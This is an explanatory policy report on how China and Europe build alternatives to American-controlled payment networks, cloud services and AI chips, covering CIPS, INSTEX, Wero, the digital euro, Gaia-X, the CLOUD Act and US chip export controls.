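China's central bank announced plans for the Cross-Border Interbank Payment System, CIPS, in 2012, two years before the sanctions over Crimea. At the time, cross-border payments in yuan went through clearing banks in places such as Hong Kong and through accounts that foreign banks held in China. CIPS opened in October 2015 to bring these payments into one system with longer hours. It mainly settles payments, so it has more in common with CHIPS in New York than with SWIFT, though people often describe it as China's answer to SWIFT.

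CIPS handled about 175 trillion yuan ($24 trillion) in 2024, 43% more than in 2023. That was around $97 billion per working day, while CHIPS moved nearly 20 times as much. CIPS serves companies and banks, not ordinary shoppers, and its 8.2 million payments averaged about $3 million each.

In mid-2025 CIPS had about 175 direct participants, which hold accounts in the system, and about 1,500 indirect ones, which reach it through a direct participant. Many direct participants are foreign branches of Chinese banks. CIPS has its own message format and channels, but a bank in Brazil or Kenya that wants to send yuan often messages its direct participant through SWIFT because it already uses it. An estimate widely circulated in 2022 put the share of CIPS payments that relied on SWIFT messages at about 80%. China has since pressed banks and companies to use CIPS's own software, so the share has probably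 fallen, but it's hard to say by how much without new figures.

China has a large advantage over Russia because it is the main trading partner of much of the world, which gives many companies a reason to hold some yuan. Since 2023 China has made more of its own cross-border payments in yuan than in dollars. Elsewhere the yuan is still a minor currency, and in 2025 it accounted for around 3% of the value of international payments sent through SWIFT, against nearly half for the dollar. SWIFT's figures understate the yuan's share because they leave out some CIPS traffic, but the missing traffic would have to be very large to close the gap. The Chinese government limits movements of money in and out of the country, so foreigners are reluctant to hold yuan they may not be able to invest or exchange freely, and better software cannot solve that problem.

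Chinese banks' treatment of Russia shows that CIPS gives its users only limited protection from American sanctions. In December 2023 President Biden signed an order that threatened foreign banks with secondary sanctions for helping Russia's arms industry. Over the following months large Chinese banks delayed or refused many payments from Russia, including yuan payments that did not pass through the United States. They did this to protect their own dollar business, even though CIPS was available and the Chinese government opposed the sanctions. Some of the trade moved to small regional banks that did little business in dollars. China had used a small bank this way before. Bank of Kunlun handled payments for Iranian oil and stayed open after the United States put it under sanctions in 2012.

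CIPS would be most useful if the United States imposed broad sanctions on China's large banks, which has not yet happened. Those banks would then have no dollar business left to protect, and their customers would immediately need a working payment system in yuan.

### INSTEX: a payment channel that companies did not dare to use

In May 2018 Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear agreement with Iran and restored sanctions on foreign companies that traded there. France, Germany and Britain, all American allies, wanted to save the agreement, and European governments tried to protect trade with Iran. The EU updated a law that forbade European companies to obey the sanctions.

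The companies left Iran anyway. The French oil company Total, which had signed a contract for a large Iranian gas field in 2017, said that American banks took part in more than 90% of its financing, American investors owned over 30% of its shares, and it had more than $10 billion of capital in the United States. A fine for breaking the EU law would have been small compared with losing all of that. In the terms of Clayton and colleagues' model, no European law narrowed the gap that gave the United States its power over Total.

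In January 2019 France, Germany and Britain set up INSTEX, the Instrument in Support of Trade Exchanges, in Paris, with an initial capital of €3,000. They designed it to settle trade with Iran without sending money into or out of the country. Suppose a German company sells €100,000 of medicine to Iran while a French company buys €100,000 of Iranian pistachios. INSTEX would have the French buyer pay the German seller. A partner organisation in Tehran would have the Iranian medicine importer pay the pistachio exporter in rials. American officials would then have no bank transfer to or from Iran to block.

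INSTEX could work only if trade was balanced, because European purchases from Iran had to pay for European sales to it. Oil was by far Iran's largest export, and European refiners had stopped buying it. The EU's imports from Iran fell from more than €9 billion in 2018 to less than €1 billion in 2019. INSTEX began with food, medicine and medical devices, which American sanctions already exempted, and never expanded to oil. That made the scheme safer for its founders but gave Iran little reason to want it.

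INSTEX also did not protect companies from the larger threat of losing their American business. It hid the payment from American banks, but the manufacturer, shipper and insurer of the goods were still exposed. In May 2019 a senior US Treasury official warned the head of INSTEX in a letter that the organisation and its users could lose access to the American financial system. Companies that sold medicine to Iran legally already found banks reluctant to help, and few wanted to try a new channel that Washington had singled out.

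Six more European states joined INSTEX as shareholders in late 2019, and Spain followed. On 31 March 2020 the German government announced that INSTEX had completed its first transaction, a delivery of medical goods that reportedly cost about €500,000. INSTEX completed no others before its shareholders decided to close it in March 2023. They blamed Iran for blocking further deals, while Iran complained that the Europeans had promised to protect its oil trade but had delivered only one shipment of medicine.

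Switzerland, by contrast, opened a channel for selling food and medicine to Iran in 2020 with the US Treasury's written assurance, which it received in return for detailed information on each deal. This made Swiss exporters and their bank feel safer, but Washington still decided what they could sell.

### Why governments can replace domestic payments quickly

Within its own borders, a government can require banks to connect to a new payment system, shops to accept its cards and employers to pay wages through it. This removes most of the usual disadvantage of a new network, which is having few users. Russia issued the first card on its national network, Mir, less than two years after passing the law to create it.

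A country may build its own payment system without having been cut off from a foreign one. Brazil's central bank published the basic requirements for Pix, an instant payment system, in 2018 and opened it in November 2020, aiming to lower costs and increase competition. It required every bank with more than 500,000 customer accounts to take part, and most Brazilian adults now use Pix. In July 2025 the US government opened a trade investigation into Brazil that covered the Brazilian government's support for its own electronic payment service, which suggests that American companies saw Pix as a competitor.

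Foreign banks do not have to obey such orders, so someone has to persuade them, one country at a time, that a new connection is worth its cost and the risk of offending the United States. Connecting may cost a payment app little, but a bank that clears dollars can face a very large risk. Travellers from Brazil therefore still carry Visa and Mastercard cards.

The European Union falls between these situations. Its laws bind banks in 27 countries, so it can treat payments between Lisbon and Helsinki as domestic. A 2024 law requires euro-area banks to receive and send instant euro transfers at any hour, for no more than they charge for ordinary transfers. This gives any European payment service a ready-made way to move money across borders, though the service still has to persuade shops and customers to use it.

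### Wero tries to join up national systems

Non-European companies process nearly two-thirds of card transactions in the euro area. In 13 countries, shoppers who don't use cash depend entirely on international card schemes or mobile services, according to the European Central Bank's *Progress on the preparation phase of a digital euro*. Of the 20 countries the report covers, 11 have a national payment service with more than 10% of the market for payments between people and nine have one for online shopping, but only five (Belgium, France, Germany, Italy and Portugal) have one for payments in shops.

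Those five kept the national networks that their banks had built decades ago, but other countries gave theirs up. The Netherlands replaced its PIN network with Mastercard's and Visa's debit cards by 2012, and Ireland closed its Laser card in 2014. Outside the euro area, Britain had already merged its Switch card into Mastercard's Maestro brand. American cards worked abroad as well as at home, and running two systems cost more than running one. Few people then worried that the United States might use card networks to coerce its allies.

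European banks have tried to build a continental network before. A group of them began work on a card scheme, Monnet, in 2008 and gave up in 2012. In 2020, 16 banks founded the European Payments Initiative (EPI), again to launch a card, which press reports estimated would cost about €1.5 billion. By March 2022 most of the Spanish banks and several others had left, and EPI dropped the card that month. Visa and Mastercard were pulling out of Russia at the time, but European banks still couldn't agree to pay for a replacement. EU caps on card fees probably made it easier to drop the card, because they keep American cards cheap for shops and leave little profit for a rival.

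The remaining members built a cheaper system, Wero, which opened in 2024. It is a phone service that moves money directly between bank accounts by instant transfer, so it needs no card network. It began with payments between people in Belgium, France and Germany. According to EPI, retail payments started in Germany at the end of 2025, with France and Belgium following during 2026. The member banks pay for Wero, so it adds little to public spending.

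Wero had 43.5 million registered users after its first year, according to EPI's *After 12 months of existence, Wero has successfully positioned itself on payments* (2025), and more than 75 million by November 2026. But EPI does not disclose how many people use Wero regularly or how much they spend, as Hesse (2026) points out in *Wero meldet mehr als 75 Millionen registrierte Nutzer*. Many users also came from older services that Wero took over. EPI planned to move at least 15 million people from Payconiq in Luxembourg and iDEAL, the main online payment service in the Netherlands. Once complete, those transfers would account for nearly half of the growth since September 2025. Moving existing users is a sensible way to start a network, but it doesn't show how many people have chosen Wero over a card.

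Wero will reach online shops sooner than physical ones. Adyen, a Dutch company that processes payments for many retailers, has been testing it with selected merchants since September 2026 and is adding it in stages, according to *Wero bekommt prominente Unterstützung im Onlinehandel* (Hesse, 2026). For physical shops, EPI has joined a body that sets common standards for payment terminals and plans to expand in several countries from 2027, according to *Wero plant den nächsten Schritt beim Bezahlen in Europa* (Hesse, 2026). Austrian customers should get the service by early 2028, after Erste Bank and several Raiffeisen banks bought into EPI, according to *Wero* (trend, 2026).

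Other countries already have popular services of their own and don't want to replace them. In September 2026 EPI therefore joined Spain's Bizum, Italy's Bancomat, Portugal's MB WAY and the Nordic service Vipps MobilePay in founding a company in Madrid to connect them. Together they have 130 million users in 13 countries, according to *Wero wird Teil eines riesigen europäischen Bezahlnetzes* (Hesse, 2026). A Spanish customer could then pay a German one without changing apps. Vipps MobilePay, which joined because its users would gain from the connection, also brings in Norway, which is outside the EU.

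Wero replaces the card network, but it runs on phones whose operating systems come from Apple and Google. Payments can fail at that layer too, as they did for Russians using Apple Pay in March 2022.

### The digital euro

The digital euro would be electronic cash, a direct claim on the European Central Bank (ECB) that people could spend in shops or online and send to each other. Banks would provide the accounts and the app, and basic services would be free for individuals. One version would work offline. Lawmakers asked the ECB to test limits of up to €3,000 on what each person could hold, so that savers would not empty their bank accounts in a crisis.

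The ECB began studying a digital euro in 2021, before Visa and Mastercard left Russia and before Trump's second term. Supporters now put more emphasis on independence. BNN Bloomberg's *Digital euro clears key hurdle* (2026) describes the project as a way to rely less on American credit cards "at a time of fraying transatlantic relationships". As with Ariane and Galileo, American conduct has made an existing plan easier to defend.

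The ECB expects to spend about €1.3 billion developing the digital euro before its first issue in 2029, and about €320 million a year after that. Banks would have to invest another €4 billion to €5.8 billion. At the midpoint of that range, the upfront total is about €6.2 billion. If Europe spreads this over four years and the system lasts 15, the break-even rule gives a yearly cost, including running costs, of about €860 million at a 3% discount rate, or roughly €2.50 for each person in the euro area.

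Whether the digital euro is worth its cost depends on which other payment services would still work if American cards stopped. Suppose, for illustration, that a cut-off would cost the euro area €80 billion, about half a per cent of a year's output. If the digital euro avoided half of that loss, it would pay for itself if the yearly risk of a cut-off were at least about 2%. If Wero and the national schemes already worked in most shops, the digital euro might avoid only a further tenth of the loss, and the threshold would rise to about 11%. The case for it is strongest in countries such as Ireland and Slovakia, which have no sizeable national payment service. This calculation leaves out the money merchants may save in normal years by having a cheaper alternative to cards.

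To address the problem that defeated Monnet and EPI's card, the draft law would make the digital euro legal tender. Most shops that take electronic payments would have to accept it, but customers would not have to use it. In the ECB's survey, 66% of respondents were interested in trying it, but that is weak evidence that they would give up a card that already works.

The digital euro's timetable now depends on politicians. The European Commission proposed the law in June 2023, but the European Parliament voted to open talks with member states only on 9 July 2026 (Bonini, *Euro digitale, il Parlamento dice "sì"*, 2026). The ECB needs the law by the end of 2026 to keep to its date of 2029. A pilot will start in the second half of 2027 with 36 payment companies, 19 national central banks and a test version that is not legal tender, according to The Brussels Times' *EU edges closer to digital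 euro with 2027 pilot plans revealed* (2026). Central bank staff will use the test version to pay one another, online shops and places such as cafeterias near their work (ECB, 2026). Because only they will use it, the pilot will test the technology but can't show whether the public wants a digital euro.

On 19 November 2026, negotiators ended more than 14 hours of talks on rules for the digital euro without a deal. Coinlabs' *Euro digitale, l'UE rinvia l'accordo sulle regole* (2026), citing the Italian news agency ANSA, reports that they could not agree on access for people under foreign sanctions that the EU does not recognise. The disputed cases include judges of the International Criminal Court whom the United States has sanctioned. One of them, the French judge Nicolas Guillou, said in 2025 that he had lost the use of American cards in Europe and accounts with American companies such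 as Amazon.

An EU law can require a bank to give a judge under US sanctions a digital euro account. A bank that also clears dollars would then have to choose, as Total did in 2018, between following a European rule and protecting its American business. The Commission's original proposal has public bodies such as post offices serve people without a bank account. That might be safer for the judge, because a post office has much less American business to lose.

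## European cloud computing: long dependence with little substitution

Amazon, where the sanctioned French judge lost his account, also owns the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS, Microsoft and Google, all American, run much of the computing of European companies and governments. European governments have paid for alternatives since at least 2012, but European providers' share of their home market has roughly halved since 2017.

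A cloud provider rents out computing over a network. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) describes three kinds of service. Customers can rent infrastructure, such as processing and storage, and install their own software on it. They can rent a platform with tools for building and running their own programs. Or they can rent finished applications, such as office software and video calling. Without a provider, a company has to buy enough machines for its busiest day and employ people to maintain them.

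### What it costs to leave

Moving the data is often the cheapest part of switching cloud providers. Copying a petabyte (a million gigabytes) out of AWS's data centres cost a little over $50,000 at its published prices in 2024. That year AWS, Google and Microsoft all dropped such transfer charges for customers leaving their clouds entirely.

Switching cloud providers is expensive mainly because of the software. Code that relies on one provider's own database or login system works only there, so a customer who leaves has to rewrite it and train staff on new tools. European providers also offer fewer services, so a customer may have to combine services from several suppliers to match what AWS sells as one package.

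Henri d'Agrain, head of Cigref, an association of large French IT users, gave a parliamentary inquiry the example of VMware. Its software divides one physical server into many virtual ones, and all of Cigref's members were using it when the American chipmaker Broadcom announced in 2022 that it would buy the company. Broadcom then raised prices steeply. D'Agrain says in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 36* (2026) that a large organisation takes three to five years to leave VMware. Its services have to keep running, so it may have to renew the old contract on the new terms while it pays for the move, and it often ends up with a system that does the same job as before.

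In Clayton and colleagues' model, the cost of leaving limits what a supplier can demand. Broadcom used its customers' difficulty in leaving to raise prices, without any government involvement. D'Agrain says his members have similar complaints about SAP, a German company, so buying from a European supplier does not remove this kind of dependence.

### Market shares and the €264 billion

European providers more than tripled their cloud revenue in Europe between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold, to €61 billion. Their share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed at about that level, according to Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers' Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025). AWS, Microsoft and Google together hold 70% of the European market, while the largest European providers, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, hold 2% each. American providers invest about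 €10 billion in Europe every quarter, which Synergy's analyst calls "an impossible hill to climb" for challengers.

Politicians more often quote a much larger number, €264 billion a year, from *La Dépendance technologique aux softwares & cloud services américains* (2025), a study that Cigref commissioned from the French economics consultancy Asterès. Trade statistics were of little use because American companies book so much of their European business in Ireland. Asterès therefore interviewed the heads of IT at six large French companies and scaled up their answers to the whole EU.

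| Step in the estimate | Result |
|---|---|
| EU companies' yearly spending on cloud services and software | €400 billion |
| Part that goes to American suppliers (83%) | €330 billion |
| Part of that value created in the United States (80%) | €264 billion |

Asterès describes the last step as the least certain. It checked the total against published estimates of the European market, which range from €300 billion to €550 billion. Applying the same percentages to those estimates gives about €200 billion to €365 billion, so the result is believable only as an order of magnitude.

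The €264 billion estimate has also changed meaning as people repeat it. The EU's Open Source Strategy, quoted in Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), presents it as what the EU spends on proprietary American IT. But the estimate leaves out public bodies and households, and the companies' payments to American suppliers come to €330 billion. Most of this money probably buys software, since the three big providers' 70% share of the cloud market Synergy measures is only about €43 billion.

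Costs are also rising quickly. In a second Asterès study, 54 heads of IT reported average increases of 8.7% a year over three years, and of as much as 51% when they renewed a contract, according to CIO Platform Nederland's *Rapidly rising cloud and software costs weigh on the European economy* (2026). Cigref, which represents the buyers, paid for this study too.

### Gaia-X

France first tried to create cloud companies directly. In 2012 the state committed €150 million to two of them, Cloudwatt and Numergy, which had to compete with each other as well as Amazon. Neither won many customers, and the telecoms company Orange closed Cloudwatt in early 2020. The World Economic Forum's *The myth of AI sovereignty* concludes that the French effort never reached a meaningful scale.

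The German economy minister, Peter Altmaier, presented Gaia-X in October 2019, and in June 2020 the German and French governments announced 22 founding members, including Deutsche Telekom, SAP, Siemens, BMW, Orange and the French cloud provider OVHcloud. The founders planned common rules that would let customers combine services from many small providers and move freely between them. Gaia-X itself would own no data centres, though many people expected it to become a European rival to AWS.

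Within about two years the Gaia-X association had more than 300 members, among them AWS, Microsoft, Google and the Chinese companies Alibaba and Huawei. Only companies with European headquarters could sit on its board. Supporters of open membership argued that common rules would be useless if the largest providers ignored them. Critics said Gaia-X was letting the dominant companies help write rules meant to weaken their hold. Scaleway, a French provider and founding member, announced in November 2021 that it was leaving.

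Gaia-X published technical specifications, labels for services that meet European requirements, and software for checking them. Carmakers and their suppliers used some of its ideas in Catena-X, a network for sharing supply-chain data. But a ministry that wanted to leave Microsoft still had to find another provider itself. Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (2025) judged that Europe's dependence on American cloud infrastructure "seems set to stay" despite Gaia-X.

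Public funding in Europe was also small for the size of the task. In December 2023 the European Commission approved up to €1.2 billion of aid from seven countries for cloud research and development. By Synergy's figure, the American providers invest that much in Europe in about eleven days. D'Agrain thinks governments also spread their support too thinly. He names five French providers of high-security cloud services and doubts that such a crowded field can produce a European champion. For Ariane, governments had put one country in charge of a single rocket.

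### How American law reaches European customers

In 2013 American prosecutors obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland, and Microsoft refused to hand them over. Congress settled the question in March 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires providers under American jurisdiction to produce data they control, wherever they store it, when they receive a valid legal order. Providers can challenge the order in court. Separately, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications from American providers without a warrant for each person.

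In June 2025 a Microsoft France executive told French senators under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without France's agreement. He added that this had never happened.

Sanctions can cut off the service itself, as they did with bank cards. In Farrell and Newman's terms, the CLOUD Act gives the United States a panopticon and sanctions give it a chokepoint. A customer can protect stored files by encrypting them with a key the provider never holds, but encryption does not stop the provider from closing the account.

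Such cut-offs had already happened on a small scale. In April 2022 the United States sanctioned Amsterdam Trade Bank, which belonged to Russia's Alfa-Bank. Suppliers including Microsoft stopped serving it, and it went bankrupt that month. EU sanctions can have the same effect. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU sanctioned it. Microsoft restored them after Nayara sued.

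American providers have answered these worries with promises and "sovereign" products. On 30 April 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in Brussels that the company would challenge in court any government order to suspend its European cloud operations (Fortune, 2025). *Microsoft says it will 'vigorously' contest any government orders* (Chan, 2025) reports that the company would arrange to keep the service running if it were losing. Microsoft has a strong interest in keeping this promise, since a general shutdown would destroy its European business. But a promise to fight a general shutdown does little for a single customer whom American law forbids Microsoft to serve.

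AWS opened a separate European Sovereign Cloud in the German state of Brandenburg in January 2026, with its own management and staff in the EU. Amazon still owns it, so an American court could try to compel the parent company to hand over data. Two French ventures have good protection against such demands because they control the machines themselves. Bleu, owned by Orange and the consultancy Capgemini, runs Microsoft's software in its own data centres, and S3NS, a subsidiary of the defence company Thales, does the same with Google's. Both still need software updates from the United States. If Washington stopped the updates, the services would probably keep running for a while, but their security flaws would go unrepaired.

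### The prosecutor's email

On 6 February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. In May the Associated Press reported, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss service.

Microsoft disputes this account. Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC* reports Smith's statement that the company had never stopped serving the court. A spokesperson said Microsoft had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection. Digital Watch's *Microsoft allegedly blocked the email of the Chief Prosecutor* cites Microsoft's claim that the court itself had moved Khan's email to Proton. The accounts agree that Khan lost his Microsoft account after the sanctions but differ on who made the decision.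 The court did not answer questions about the effect of the sanctions from JusticeInfo, which describes the aftermath in *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*.

An American company that provides services to a sanctioned person risks heavy fines, and its staff risk up to 20 years in prison. Microsoft therefore had good reason to want the account closed, whether or not it did so itself.

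The court made backup copies of its evidence and, on 31 October 2025, confirmed that it was replacing Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package. The change covers about 1,800 workstations (*International Criminal Court Drops Microsoft 365 For Open Source openDesk Platform*, Open Source For You, 2025). OpenDesk comes from ZenDiS, a company that the German interior ministry founded in 2022. As with the European enrichment plants in 1974, the supplier's conduct brought a customer to a substitute that was already under way.

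Office software is only part of what the court would have to replace. In 2022 it signed a five-year, $2.5 million contract with the Chicago company Relativity for an evidence management system, and it stores evidence with another American company. JusticeInfo found that the court was still working with Microsoft in 2026. By then the United States had sanctioned eleven people connected with the court. Sanctions on the whole institution would affect its payroll, security and investigations, and openDesk alone could not keep those going.

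### Public bodies that left Microsoft

Several public bodies began replacing Microsoft software long before the ICC did.

| Public body | Work began | Computers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| French Gendarmerie | 2005 | About 100,000 | Almost all run Linux, a free operating system |
| City of Munich | 2004 | About 15,000 | Finished in 2013; council voted in 2017 to return to Windows |
| Schleswig-Holstein, Germany | 2021 | About 30,000 | Most have switched to LibreOffice, a free office package |
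| Austrian armed forces | 2021 | About 16,000 | LibreOffice since 2025 |
| International Criminal Court | 2025 | About 1,800 | Under way |

The Gendarmerie, France's military police, replaced its office software first, then its browser and email program, and only later Windows. By then its staff already knew most of the programs they would use on Linux. The Gendarmerie saves about €2 million a year on licences.

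The state of Schleswig-Holstein expected to save more than €15 million in licence fees in 2026, against a one-off cost of €9 million that year. At that rate the savings would cover the cost in about seven months, not counting the working time staff lose. In autumn 2025 the state finished moving more than 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft's email system. Judges and police officers complained of late and missing messages, and the digital minister, Dirk Schrödter, apologised to staff. By December almost 80% of workplaces outside the tax administration had switched to LibreOffice. Many of the rest depended on specialised programs that work only with Microsoft Office.

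Munich's experience shows that a finished migration to Linux can be undone. The city said the switch had saved more than €10 million, but staff complained about documents that other authorities could not open properly, and a new mayor was sceptical. The city budgeted about €50 million for the return to Windows. Its IT was also badly organised, with responsibility split among many departments, so people blamed Linux for some problems that Windows would not have solved.

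Most buyers have stayed with their existing suppliers. In late 2025, after the news about the ICC, Bavaria's finance ministry was negotiating a Microsoft contract that critics said would cost nearly €1 billion over five years, while Schleswig-Holstein was switching its last offices away from Microsoft. The European Commission also still uses Microsoft 365. When the EU's data protection supervisor ruled in March 2024 that this use broke the EU's own privacy rules, the Commission changed its contract and settings.

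### What EU rules require

As of 2026, very little EU law requires anyone to leave an American cloud provider. The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives customers a right to switch and abolishes switching charges from January 2027. This mainly helps with the cost of moving data, which was already small. No cloud service is yet subject to the stricter obligations of the Digital Markets Act, though the Commission opened investigations into Amazon and Microsoft in November 2025.

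An earlier attempt at stronger rules failed. Until 2023 a draft EU security certificate for cloud services included a top level for providers immune to foreign laws such as the CLOUD Act. D'Agrain told the French inquiry that American industry associations objected in May 2023 and that Secretary of State Antony Blinken sent a diplomatic note in September. When the draft reappeared in March 2024, it no longer had the immunity criteria. The Commission said the law allowed only technical criteria. D'Agrain thinks American pressure and German fears for car exports mattered more. If so, the supplier protected its power by discouraging its buyers from favouring home suppliers, as the model predicts.

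The Commission returned to the problem on 3 June 2026 with its proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), which would create four levels of assurance for cloud services sold to public bodies.

| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure and customer data in the EU |
| 2 | Staff in the EU as well, and safeguards against foreign access to data and foreign sanctions |
| 3 | EU ownership and control, with exceptions for approved countries |
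| 4 | EU control of the provider and its software, with no exceptions |

Every public buyer would need at least level 1. Governments would assess which activities matter to public order, such as policing or border control, and require a higher level for those. Buyers would also have to give points for a bid's contribution to European technology, but the proposal suggests a maximum of 15 out of 120.

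An American company can store data in Europe and qualify for level 1, so Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) overstates the case when it asserts that no American provider can legally meet the standards. *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), a report by Irion and Zuzanna Warso for the research group Open Future, argues that the act would probably preserve the status quo, because about 70% of public-sector activities would stay at level 1 and level 2 would leave room for American "sovereign cloud" arrangements. CCIA's *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (2026) argues instead that the proposal goes too far. CCIA is one of the American industry associations that d'Agrain says objected to the certificate in 2023.

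The act would create captive demand only among the minority of public services at levels 3 and 4. Parliament and the member states were still working on it in November 2026, when members of Parliament said it should increase European control and help European companies grow (Euronews, *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure*, 2026).

### Has spending moved?

The available figures show little change. If the European share stayed at 15% in 2025 while the market grew by the 24% that Synergy expected, European providers gained about €2 billion in sales and their competitors about €12 billion. In mid-2025, months after the sanctions on Khan, IDC's *European Public Cloud Spending Holds Strong Amid U.S. Tariffs* (2025) forecast that European spending on public cloud services, including software, would rise from $229 billion in 2025 to $452 billion in 2029. Such forecasts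 may miss a recent change in attitudes, and large contracts last several years, so a decision made in 2025 might not affect market shares until 2028.

Public tenders are an earlier sign of substitution, but they are small. In October 2025 the Commission invited bids for sovereign cloud services worth up to €180 million over six years, or up to an average of €30 million a year. European providers would need another €610 million in annual revenue to gain one percentage point of the 2024 market.

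By Clayton and colleagues' arithmetic, a 15% share for European providers would already protect Europe from much of the pressure if those providers could take on every new customer. No European provider has the capacity to replace AWS or Microsoft quickly. The alternatives are even smaller in office software, where D'Agrain estimates that about 70% of companies use Microsoft 365 and nearly 20% use Google's package.

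D'Agrain says most large companies now keep their most sensitive data on their own machines and use American clouds for the rest. This limits what a foreign government could read, and it costs far less than leaving American clouds entirely. It would do much less to keep a company working if its email, payroll and customer systems stopped on the same day.

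## AI chips: what US controls did to China's own industry

The American cloud services that Europeans rent depend heavily on chips from Nvidia, a Californian company whose processors train and run many of the world's AI models. Europeans can buy as many of these chips as they can afford, but since 2022 the US government has stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips to China and has tried to stop Chinese factories from making equally good ones. China was already paying for a substitute by then, so the main question is how much the US controls added to that effort.

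### Three earlier computer denials

From 1950 to 1994 the United States and its allies ran the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), an informal body in Paris. It kept lists of goods, including computers, that no member would sell to communist countries without the others' consent. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union and its allies largely gave up their own computer designs and copied IBM's System/360, partly to use its existing software. Their copies appeared in the early 1970s, about seven years after the originals, and later generations were also based on American machines that were already old.

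Some restricted exports also got past CoCom, because every member had companies that wanted the business. Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers, with control equipment from the Norwegian company Kongsberg. Toshiba Machine had told the Japanese authorities that it was exporting simpler models. Purchases like this gave the Soviet Union useful machines but didn't enable its own industry to keep up.

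In the mid-1960s the United States denied licences for large IBM and Control Data computers that the French atomic energy commission wanted for its work on a hydrogen bomb, even though France was an ally. General Electric had also just bought control of Bull, France's largest computer maker. In 1966 President Charles de Gaulle's government responded with the Plan Calcul, which merged smaller firms into a new company, CII, and steered public orders to it.

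CII's first large machines were American designs that it built under licence, and IBM kept more than half of the French market. The government gave up in 1975 and merged CII into Honeywell-Bull, which was partly American. Captive demand had kept CII in business for nine years but gave private customers no reason to choose it. France had tested its hydrogen bomb in August 1968, before CII had a large computer of its own design. Italy's main computer maker, Olivetti, sold its electronics division to General Electric in 1964. Italy launched no comparable plan and ended up in much the same position as France.

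The third denial seems to have led quickly to a Chinese success. China's Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest supercomputer, ran on Intel processors. In February 2015 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for sales to the centres behind it, citing nuclear weapons research, and Intel could not deliver the chips for a planned upgrade. In June 2016 another Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, became the world's fastest, with 40,960 Chinese-designed processors. It was nearly three times as fast as Tianhe-2 on the standard test.

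Sixteen months is too short to design a processor and build a machine the size of TaihuLight. Its chips came from a family that had already powered a Chinese supercomputer in 2011. Tianhe-2, the machine that actually lost its Intel chips, did not get Chinese replacements until about 2018. TaihuLight also had slow memory. On a test that depends more on moving data than on arithmetic, it reached 0.3% of its theoretical speed and was slower than Tianhe-2. Memory is still the scarcest part of Chinese AI chips.

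### What the present controls cover

An AI chip depends on suppliers in several countries. Nvidia designs its processors with specialised, mostly American software. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, prints the circuits on silicon wafers using machines from the Netherlands, the United States and Japan. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. The US government now restricts Chinese access at each of these stages.

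| Date | Main step |
|---|---|
| May 2019 | American companies need a licence to supply Huawei, a Chinese maker of phones, network equipment and chips |
| May and August 2020 | Foreign factories that use American technology need one too |
| October 2022 | Licences for the best AI chips sold to China, and for machines and American staff that help to make advanced chips there |
| October 2023 | Wider limits catch the weaker chips that Nvidia had designed for China |
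| December 2024 | Controls on HBM and more machines, and restrictions on 140 more companies |
| 2025 | Stricter checks on orders at foreign factories (January), a licence for Nvidia's H20 (April) and a brief halt to sales of design software (May to July) |

American export controls normally apply to goods that leave the United States or contain enough American parts. The foreign direct product rule extends them to goods that foreign factories make with certain American software or machines. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC uses American machines, so it needs an American licence to deliver chips designed by China's Huawei. It stopped taking Huawei's orders in May 2020.

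Every advanced chip factory needs American machines, which gives the United States leverage over chipmaking. But Washington needed other countries to restrict the machines they make. The most important are lithography machines, which use light to project circuit patterns onto wafers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the kind that uses extreme ultraviolet light, which prints the finest patterns. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, ordered one in 2018, but the Dutch government, under American pressure, never let ASML deliver it. The Netherlands and Japan added controls on some older machines in 2023.

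For finished chips, the main US limit is on a score called total processing performance, which is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 can do 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so it scored about 15,800 when the limit was 4,800. In 2022 the rule covered only chips that also had fast links to other chips, so Nvidia sold China the H800, an H100 with slower links. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s.

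The 2023 rule dropped the condition about links. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores only about 2,400 but has faster memory than the H100. The faster memory made it useful for inference (running a finished model for users), because a chip doing inference often spends more time fetching data than calculating.

### The H20 and the H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence for Nvidia's H20 chip as well, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments. The administration changed its mind in July after lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its H20 revenue from China.

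By then China had lost interest in buying Nvidia's H20 chip. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had said on television that he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July over alleged security risks in the H20, and officials discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

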